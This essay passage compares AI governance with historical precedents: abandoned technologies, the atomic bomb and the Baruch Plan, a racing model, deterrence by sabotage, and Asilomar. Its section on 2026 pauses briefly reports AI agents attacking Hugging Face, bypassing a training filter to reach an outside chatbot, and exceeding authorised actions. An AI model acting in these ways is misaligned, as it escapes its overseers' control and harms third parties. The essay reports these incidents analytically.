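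Nobody gave up electric cars out of concern for other people, so they aren't an example of a resisted temptation in AI Impacts' sense. At most, their history is evidence against the claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same way whatever people choose, and only if Kirsch and Mom are right that a different outcome was realistically possible.

### Resisted, or not good enough?

Coding these cases, or sorting them into categories, is hard. A government that abandons a weapon may have feared the consequences, or it may have learned that the weapon would be late, expensive and unreliable. Officials have reasons to give the first explanation when the second is true, and sometimes the reverse.

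The two collections differ on Excalibur, an American plan for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Maas lists it among projects that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts, which has not yet investigated the case, leaves it out of its list of possible resisted temptations and puts it in a separate list of failures to pursue an apparent advantage, alongside the periods when AI funding collapsed.

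Even a careful researcher can misclassify enough cases to distort her conclusions. Suppose that 32 of Maas's 160 candidates were really cases of restraint, and that a researcher recognised 90% of those but also mistook 20% of the other 128 for restraint. (All these figures except the 160 are invented.) She would have about 29 correct cases and 26 wrong ones, so nearly half her lessons about what makes restraint succeed would come from projects that failed for some other reason.

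Nuclear power shows that cost and opposition can both hold back the same technology. New reactors are now too expensive for American utilities, but if AI Impacts is right, this is partly because decades of opposition kept engineers from learning to build them more cheaply. The same argument is weaker for electric cars. Higher sales might have paid for better batteries, but battery makers already had plenty of reason to improve them, because submarines, telephone exchanges and petrol cars needed batteries too.

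Comparing places can help show whether a technology disappeared because it didn't work or because people objected to it. If it didn't work, it should also have disappeared where nobody objected. France and Italy had access to much the same reactors, and France built many while Italy banned them, which is good evidence that Italian politics made the difference. We can't make this comparison for geoengineering, because the taboo against it spread through a scientific community that crosses borders.

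### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have also recently paused some of their own training. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that the company's agents had probably carried out an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) said that the company had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) said that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

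OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training of its top models after an agent got past a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

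These cases are stronger than Heninger's in one respect, because the actor could clearly capture the value. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue run rate had passed US$40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*), which leaves little doubt about the financial temptation.

These episodes are much weaker evidence that anyone gave anything up. AI Impacts counts hesitation as well as outright refusal, but its three cases lasted for decades. OpenAI restarted its big training run within weeks and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it shelved, on 3 September. The companies presented their pauses as time to add safeguards, much as biologists did when they suspended some genetic experiments before the Asilomar conference. In early October, the shelved release and the September pause were too recent to judge by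 how long they lasted.

The motive is the hardest part to establish. The July attack harmed another company, which is the kind of downside AI Impacts has in mind. But OpenAI also had reasons to worry about itself. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation by 11 September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026), and a company preparing to sell shares would want to avoid another such incident. As with the electric car, there is also the question of whether the product was good enough to sell. GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been, because businesses don't want an agent on their computers that exceeds its instructions.

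On the public evidence, the August pauses don't meet the definition, but the shelved release might. None of them refutes the claim that competitors will build what is useful, because the competitors kept going. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September (Reuters, September 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). Earlier in the year, it had dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is what one would expect if the stronger claim were true, though Anthropic's partial pause in August shows that it will still stop some work.

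A much better case would be a company that keeps a model off the market for years because of the danger to other people, even though the model does what customers ask and no regulator forbids it. The company's internal records would need to show that this was the reason. If its rivals also held back, that would seriously weaken the stronger claim about competitors.

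## The atomic bomb and the attempts to control it

In 1939 a few physicists, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb, began trying to slow the bomb's development by keeping nuclear research secret. People who argue about AI cite this campaign when they discuss whether early warning helps. They also cite Soviet spying on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb, when they discuss whether a leader can stay ahead for long enough to make a technology safe. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal in 1946 for international control of atomic energy, comes up in discussions of whether rivals would accept such control over AI.

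These episodes aren't independent. The spies broke a system of secrecy that had grown out of the physicists' campaign, and their exposure may have reduced the trust that international control required.

### Five years' warning

In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, which required an atom that would release two neutrons whenever one struck it. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934, and two years later he gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, wanted to know whether Szilard was a good example of foresight. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's 72-page study of the question.

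Grace found that Szilard got several important predictions right, including that a chain reaction could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than any in existence. But his patent achieved very little. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the patent assumed a nuclear process nobody had observed. Szilard planned to look for one by firing neutrons at various elements, starting with iridium, which is 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work. To judge how useful such warnings are, we'd need to know how many equally speculative ideas failed.

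The missing process was fission, which Otto Hahn discovered in Germany in December 1938. When Szilard heard the news, he saw that splitting uranium might release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. He wanted to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the same idea within about a week, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Szilard had thought of the chain reaction more than five years earlier, but once fission was known, others saw the possibility without his help.

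Szilard's early start did leave him better prepared to act. The historian Spencer Weart says that Szilard alone had concentrated on these problems for over five years. Szilard soon persuaded American, British and Danish scientists not to publish on chain reactions. Joliot-Curie refused, and in April 1939 his team published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

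Szilard did keep some later results out of print. When Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work, Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a single source, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard's secrecy may have mattered less than it appears. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. They might have overlooked Fermi's paper as well, though they would probably have paid more attention to a Nobel prizewinner.

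Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", or on average over the ways things might have gone. She adds that this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI notes that nobody separately vetted her conclusions. Historians also disagree with Ord about Szilard's other intervention, the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Ord gives Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter, because a British report persuaded the Americans in 1941 to build it. He admits that this is speculative.

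AI Impacts lists the patent in a search for early efforts against novel risks, and asks how well each effort fits that description, whether it succeeded and, if not, how it failed. Grace's choice of case is better than it might appear, because such a search can turn up failures. When Grace asked Wellerstein for similar cases, he suggested nuclear-tipped rockets and the hydrogen bomb. Many people had foreseen the rockets by the end of the Second World War, but did little about them except invest in the technology.

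Szilard's warning shows that people can foresee a dangerous technology before it exists, and that a warning can have effects its author didn't plan. Wellerstein thinks Szilard's most important legacy was the system for screening physics papers. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary, but it gradually became military secrecy.

### The lead that survived the spies

Some people have suggested that AI developers should make their systems more powerful first and work on safety just before those systems reach general intelligence. Ord objects that a developer that did this would have almost no time for the safety work, because rivals would learn its main ideas and be close behind. He bases this on how quickly Soviet spies learned the secrets of the bomb.

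John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British research in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw it. In March 1943 the Soviets learned that a reactor could make plutonium, which gave them a second route to a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

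Ord's table of dates complicates the conclusion. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. He reports that spying is often thought to have saved the Soviets one or two years, so without it the American lead would have been five or six years. On that estimate, the United States kept between two thirds and four fifths of its lead even though the Soviets had thousands of pages of American secrets.

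The lead lasted because building a bomb took more than ideas. The Manhattan Project, the American programme, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and scientific work accounted for only 8% of its cost. The Soviets still had to build the factories and find uranium. For AI, Ord's conclusion depends on how much of a company's advantage consists of ideas. A rival who learned a training method would still need the chips and electricity to use it. But a rival who stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, could skip most of the work of training and copy the model more easily than the Soviets could have copied a stolen bomb.

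Later weapons fit Ord's warning better. By his dates, the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile one year after the Americans. They tested a hydrogen bomb one to three years after the Americans, depending on which Soviet test counts.

The Soviets also learned secrets without spies. In 1940 they realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published a long report on the project to show scientists what they could discuss. The first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission shuts a reactor down, but the second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

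Ord considers the objection that only the Soviets spied so successfully, perhaps because many Western intellectuals sympathised with communism. He partly agrees, but guesses that spying will remain effective. It is hard to tell from the history, because few other countries seriously tried to spy. The Americans and the British did surprisingly little spying on Germany until late in the war, although they had started their own bomb programmes because they feared a German bomb.

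He also warns that a process this complex might not turn out the same way twice, and that AI is not a weapon that countries are developing on the brink of total war. He still calls the five powers that attempted a bomb "something of a natural experiment". They make a rather poor one, because the British joined the American project and the Soviets copied it, which left fewer than five independent attempts.

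Even a long lead is useful only if the leader uses it to work on safety. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it spent part of the first year trying to negotiate controls on them.

### A plan that Stalin would probably have refused

In March 1946 an American committee advised by Oppenheimer proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed to negotiate, changed the proposal and presented it to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union answered with a rival plan a few days later, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

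*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a problem with the Baruch Plan that better diplomacy could hardly have solved. The plan would have come into force in stages, beginning with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the Americans would have given up their bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that the plan required them to give up both first. The inspections were also dangerous for the Soviets, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure the Americans would also have learned which sites to bomb.

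The negotiators made agreement harder to reach. Baruch rewrote the earlier proposal partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy". He then insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. His critics replied that a veto would hardly matter, since countries could still go to war with any country that broke the treaty.

People have drawn different lessons from the plan's failure. In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented it as a lesson for the next round of arms talks with Moscow. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies it to superintelligence and suggests that agreements with dictatorships are especially hard and that partial controls may be more feasible than a monopoly, though Galilei is unsure which lessons matter most. According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*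 (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and infer that rivals won't consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

That last lesson is sensible, but the Baruch Plan is weak evidence for it. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. If he was right, a fairer plan would have failed too. Unfairness then doesn't explain the outcome, so the case doesn't meet Bolinska and Martin's condition.

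Comparing likelihoods leads to the same conclusion. Suppose rivals accept fair terms under one model and no terms under another. Both models imply that the Soviets would refuse an unfair plan, so the refusal has a likelihood ratio of one and doesn't favour either model. The Soviet response to a fair plan would have distinguished them, but nobody offered such a plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the whole period is close to a single observation and that historians know much less about the Soviet side, so readers should learn from particular moments rather than mainly from the outcome. They also list many differences from AI, including that private companies lead AI development and that no AI disaster has yet shocked the world as Hiroshima did. They can suggest only remote possibilities for what might have saved international control, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a much less hostile relationship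 between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The American debate of 1945 and 1946 refutes the common claim that no government with a monopoly on a powerful weapon would even consider giving it up. But the debate offers little evidence about whether such a government would actually do so, because Baruch and his advisers supported international control only if the United States didn't have to make any substantial compromise.

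### When Germany dropped out of the race

The atomic bomb is also a possible test case for a model of AI risk that wasn't designed to explain it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They say the model also applies to similar races for other technologies.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

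Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its project would then be worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So:

- catching up isn't worthwhile if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)
- which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

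The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it takes every precaution and the risk disappears.

In the model, more information can also, surprisingly, increase the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that discover their capabilities are close take more risks.

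Many of the scientists who joined the American and British projects thought they were in such a race. Otto Frisch, who helped start the British project, said afterwards that he had gone ahead because some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. In November 1944 American intelligence officers found papers in Strasbourg which indicated that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. In the model's terms, the Allies learned that Δ was very large. The model has no option to quit, so it doesn't imply that they would end the project, only that they would stop taking risks to save time. That prediction would be refuted if the project stayed just as hurried.

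Work on the bomb seems to have become more hurried after Germany surrendered. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Los Alamos had never worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the use of the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left around the end of 1944 because Germany no longer posed a nuclear threat, but almost everyone else stayed.

Historians and participants have given several reasons for this. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1975 that Roosevelt's government had long assumed it would use the bomb, and Truman inherited the assumption and saw little reason to question it. American planners had discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target as early as May 1943, so Germany was not the only enemy they had in mind. Ord says that the main argument for using the bomb was to avoid an invasion of Japan, in which even more people might have died. Some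 officials also wanted to end the war before the Soviets could claim a share in controlling Japan. The project's cost was another reason, with more than half of it falling in 1944 alone. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed. Their most common answer was that they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

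The model still doesn't fit if the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the rival. Rotblat did remember General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. But Zaidi and Dafoe report that American officials were confident of staying ahead of the Soviets for many years, and under the model, a team that believes it has a large lead should be careful, whoever its rival is.

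A better defence is that working quickly isn't the same as being careless. The model is about the risk of a disaster that harms everyone, and the physicists had already checked whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The record shows that they hurried, but it doesn't clearly show that they gave up any precaution of that kind to save time. The test therefore counts only moderately against the model. It counts more heavily against the broader claim that developers rush only because a rival might beat them, since the Americans rushed to finish a war.

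This result shouldn't reassure anyone about AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing risk by building trust between teams and merging them. Those measures might not be enough if haste can continue after the rival has dropped out. A leading AI company could still rush to satisfy investors or justify what it has already spent.

### Forty-three studies of one analogy

Many other researchers have looked for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched two databases of academic papers, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that drew lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain. She found further studies in their reference lists and reviewed 43 in all.

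She sorts them by the problem they address:

- the early development of a transformative technology, as in the studies by Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe
- international security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites
- domestic safety rules, for which researchers look to the regulation of nuclear power

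Critics object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for such comparisons. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies develop much of it, and it is hard for outsiders to detect. Hatz replies that the analogy has three uses that don't require a close similarity. It supplies concepts for describing competition between states, it helps identify approaches that won't work, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because serious people once made similar ones.

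Her selection criteria limit how far this reply goes. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so a study that found the analogy offered no guidance would probably not have qualified. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but not of how often people who try the analogy find it helpful.

The three uses also differ in whether they provide evidence. A concept such as deterrence helps people state a claim about AI precisely, but having a word for something doesn't make it more likely to happen. The history of bold proposals provides limited evidence. It shows that governments have discussed international control of a dangerous technology at least once, though this was perhaps easier just after a catastrophic war.

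Warnings need more support than Hatz suggests. Arguing that a policy will fail for AI because it failed for the bomb assumes that the two are similar, just as much as arguing from a policy's success does. Hatz is right that differences can be informative. Critics of an IAEA for AI argue that inspectors couldn't keep track of software as they do of uranium. This is a good argument, but it relies on knowing why nuclear inspections work. Once we know that, the remaining evidence is about software, and we can use the nuclear case to decide which features of software to examine.

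Some of the 43 studies do more than this. Jeffrey Ding compared successful and failed American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Because it compares successes with failures, his study is a better test than another retelling of the Baruch Plan, though it covers few cases.

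### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the proposal that borrows most openly from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and eventually by bombing its data centres. Each country would expect this, so none would try. They think the great powers are already in this situation.

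MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had anything to gain by attacking first. MAIM, by contrast, relies on the threat of attacking first, because a country that waits until its rival has finished building its AI may be too late. Hatz fairly describes MAIM as an example of how nuclear concepts can be reimagined for AI. But because of this difference, even if mutual assured destruction is the reason the superpowers never fought a nuclear war, that success doesn't show that MAIM would work.

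It is hard to tell what a data centre is doing, which would hamper a ban on AI. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this is also a problem for MAIM. A country that can't see how close its rival is to superintelligence may strike too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. The race model suggests another difficulty. MAIM requires countries to know each other's progress, and in the model close rivals take more risks when they have this knowledge. However, the model doesn't include sabotage, and the threat of it might change the result.

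History offers some evidence about MAIM from cases in which one country learned that another was building a bomb. The Allies sabotaged Germany's heavy water supply, which shows that countries will attack a rival's project during a war. The Soviet Union faced a choice closer to the one in MAIM, because it knew that the United States was about to gain a weapon nobody else had. It had agents inside Los Alamos, one of whom worked on the explosive parts of the plutonium bomb, and it used them to copy the weapon rather than sabotage it. The two countries were allies then, which may explain the choice. But a country with agents inside an AI company might also prefer to copy the model rather than sabotage the data centre.

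After the Second World War, several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, called for threatening war. The United States didn't attack, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute partly to the public's weariness of war and partly to officials' belief that the Soviets were much further behind than they were. American officials also considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

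A fair test of MAIM would include every case in which a state discovered a rival's weapons programme and was able to damage it. If states seldom attacked rivals that could retaliate severely, that would count against the claim that sabotage is assured. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that superintelligence would be far more threatening than a bomb, and they may be right. But unless they say how threatening an AI project must look before its rivals would attack it, they could use that answer to dismiss any counterexample. The American experience suggests that governments might badly misjudge the threat from a rival's project. Many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet nuclear tests, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 surprised them.

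## Asilomar and the regulatory precedents

Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep dangerous research quiet, with mixed results. Molecular biologists are the usual example of scientists who did restrain themselves. Before anyone came to harm, they suspended some of their own experiments and then, in February 1975, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference centre in California. People who want AI developers to show similar restraint often cite the meeting.

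The events that led to Asilomar began with an experiment by Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford. In 1972 they joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a biologist who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned Berg to ask whether he realised how dangerous this would be. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and shelved the experiment.

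Biologists call DNA combined in this way recombinant. In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier way to make it, and suddenly many more people could do such experiments. The attendees asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy formed a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics.

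About 140 scientists came to Asilomar the following February, along with some lawyers and journalists. They recommended lifting the moratorium and matching precautions to the risk of each experiment, while still putting off the most dangerous experiments. The precautions included physical barriers in laboratories and weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made rules like these a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as experiments went on without harm.

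People generalize from Asilomar that scientists can foresee a new risk and restrain themselves in time. One clear case in which scientists foresaw a real danger and acted early enough to prevent it would prove that they can, but Asilomar fits only part of that description.

### Checking the success story

MIRI wanted to know whether the success story was true, as it had with Szilard's. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared the episode with the work then under way to prepare for advanced AI. She started from the features of that work that made it look unpromising to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, as he had described them to her. If Asilomar had the same features and still succeeded, they would be less of a reason for pessimism. Taking the list from a doubter was a good precaution, because an enthusiast might have picked features that the two cases were sure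 to share.

| Why AI safety work looked unpromising in 2015 | Was recombinant DNA similar? |
|---|---|
| The danger is new | Partly: the organisms were new, but laboratories already handled dangerous ones |
| Few eminent scientists are worried | No: eminent biologists led the effort |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes |
| The precautions are useless if the danger isn't real | Mostly, though general laboratory safety improved |
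| People can't safely learn from mistakes | Yes: nobody could recall a microbe that had escaped |
| People are acting 15 years or more ahead | No |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the claim about foresight. The biologists were worried about experiments they could already do. Grace found no sign that anyone foresaw the technology many years ahead, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, knew of nobody who had predicted the easier method. Szilard is a much better example of foresight, but a worse example of successful restraint.

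AI has become more like recombinant DNA since Grace wrote. In 2015 AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI's risks, but in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent, backed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Asilomar is also a closer comparison now for the dangers that are no longer years away, such as the kind shown by the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

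### A danger that hardly existed

Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. Scientists still disagree about whether the biologists of 1975 should have known this. Grace points out that the biologists could have been right to take precautions even if they thought a disaster unlikely. But the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the precautions worked, because it would have been just as likely if they were useless. One reason to doubt them is that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed.

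Grace also shows why moderately good precautions might not be enough. Suppose organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and new rules halve the chance of an escape. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the rules halve the problem. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, the rules only increase the average wait for it from one month to two. Rules modelled on Asilomar would therefore be more useful against AI accidents that people can recover from than against a single accident that they can't.

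The best evidence of restraint is the moratorium, which everyone observed for about seven months, although some disagreed with it and nobody enforced it. This refutes the claim that scientists never voluntarily give up exciting research. The sacrifice was fairly small, though, because the moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment. The committee kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. Grace couldn't tell whether the biologists would have stopped most of their work if the danger had looked much worse. A significant minority of those at Asilomar thought nobody should ever constrain science.

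People who think the fears about AI are exaggerated could cite the same history, since eminent experts raised an alarm and the harm never came. It is a clearer false alarm than the ozone layer, because the precautions don't explain the absence of harm. But like the coffee scare, it is a single chosen case, and the precautions were a fairly small burden, at least compared with an epidemic of cancer, one of the harms the biologists feared.

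### What the agenda left out

Baltimore told the opening session that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. He thought the second subject was so full of values and politics that it would confuse the technical discussion. Sheldon Krimsky, whose 1982 history Grace relies on, complained that the scientists considered only the experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored what companies might do with the technology. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) argues that the scientists reduced a broad political question to a technical one about containing organisms, which helped them keep control of the decision.

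The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut objects to the whole approach. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), he thinks the public should help decide what a technology is for, rather than leaving that decision to the people who stand to profit from it. In the Asilomar story, experts decide what the danger is and when the public should worry, and everyone else defers.

The participants also wanted to avoid legislation. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what they might owe if their research hurt anyone. His talk frightened many of them, and they produced recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and backed the recommendations overwhelmingly. The organisers kept editing the text afterwards. They also refused to publish one working group's dissent at length, which Krimsky attributes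 to a fear that visible disagreement would encourage outsiders to take control.

If the threat of lawsuits produced the rules, Asilomar is better evidence for the power of the law than for scientists' self-restraint. The scientists' motives seem to have changed over time. Berg shelved his experiment after a telephone call from another biologist, long before Dworkin spoke, so worry about harm was probably enough for him. By 1975, fear of liability and legislation was affecting what the scientists wrote. Someone who wants AI companies to regulate themselves can fairly cite Berg's decision, but can't assume that the later rules would have appeared without outside pressure.

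Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting worked because its agenda was narrow. Biologists could agree on how to contain a bacterium, but they had no special expertise in deciding whether anyone should engineer people. A similar process for stem cell research failed, apparently because that dispute was about values. Berg also thinks that inviting so many journalists helped win the public's trust. He and another organiser, Maxine Singer, point out that the NIH could relax its guidelines as knowledge improved, which might have been harder with a law.

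The defenders and the critics agree that the agenda was narrow, but disagree about whether a wider discussion would have gone badly. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was a small test of this. Its city council temporarily stopped the research and set up a review board, mostly of non-scientists, which let the work go ahead with some extra precautions. One city can't settle the question, but public involvement there didn't lead to the lasting ban that many scientists feared.

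The lesson for AI therefore depends on whose account one accepts. Berg's account suggests that developers should hold a technical meeting early and let reporters in. Hurlbut's suggests that the public should have a say in what AI is for before developers set the agenda. Boyer called the conference a nightmare, and his colleague Stanley Cohen said people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, which suggests a third lesson, that experts can frighten one another into agreement. More research into what happened in 1975 could help test Cohen's claim, but it couldn't settle the dispute between Berg and Hurlbut, which is partly about who ought to decide.

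Berg thought the approach had a limit that is important for AI. He wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should act before companies dominate a field, because after that "it will simply be too late." However, Grace reports that biotechnology companies voluntarily followed the NIH guidelines, and did so more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives and more money for safety. But those companies were entering a field that already had rules, which were getting looser, whereas AI companies already dominate their field.

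Many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar in 2000 to discuss whether the model still applied. According to Blue and Hogan, those present agreed that it didn't, because commercial interests had become too powerful and views of biotechnology too polarised. Some of the discussion at the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 was about containment, and an organiser of that discussion writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 meeting led people to equate physical containment with safety. That idea is little help with organisms meant for release, such as modified crops or microbes that clean up pollution. It is also little help with most AI systems, which developers build for public use.

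### A borrowed name

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and others to a conference at Asilomar. The conference produced 23 voluntary guidelines called the Asilomar AI Principles. The name recalled the biologists' success, but the principles included no request to stop a particular experiment. Blue and Hogan find many of them vague. One, for instance, is that researchers and policymakers should have a "healthy" exchange, with no explanation of what would make it healthy.

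Six years later, in March 2023, the institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter quoted one of the Asilomar AI Principles in support. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company observed the pause. The biologists who called for the earlier moratorium were prominent in their field and would have to observe it themselves, whereas most people who signed the letter were not training such systems.

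Blue and Hogan think the institute used the Asilomar name to make its concerns about the distant future look respectable, and to draw attention away from the harm AI already does. They contrast the 1975 meeting, which dealt with laboratory hazards that its participants understood, with the 2017 speculation about superintelligence. They are right that AI was already harming people in 2017, while recombinant DNA had harmed nobody in 1975. But they overstate the rest of the contrast. Grace found that people in the 1970s often called the risks of recombinant DNA speculative, and that most of the participants probably lacked the knowledge of epidemiology needed to assess them.

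It's hard to say how often this kind of restraint works, because people have seldom tried it. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, an admittedly light survey, defines an "Asilomar" as scientists calling for a moratorium on their own research until they can meet to sort out the issues. It finds at least two, plus several doubtful cases. Other meetings have copied the style, including one Berg helped to organise, a 2015 workshop on heritable changes to human genes. That workshop did not stop He Jiankui, a scientist in China, from editing human embryos three years later.

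### Two reports with several precedents

Policy reports often draw on several precedents at once, which makes it more important how the precedents are chosen. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these mainly because influential people had already proposed governing AI in similar ways. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the IAEA. Vermeer also wanted technologies that differed from one another.

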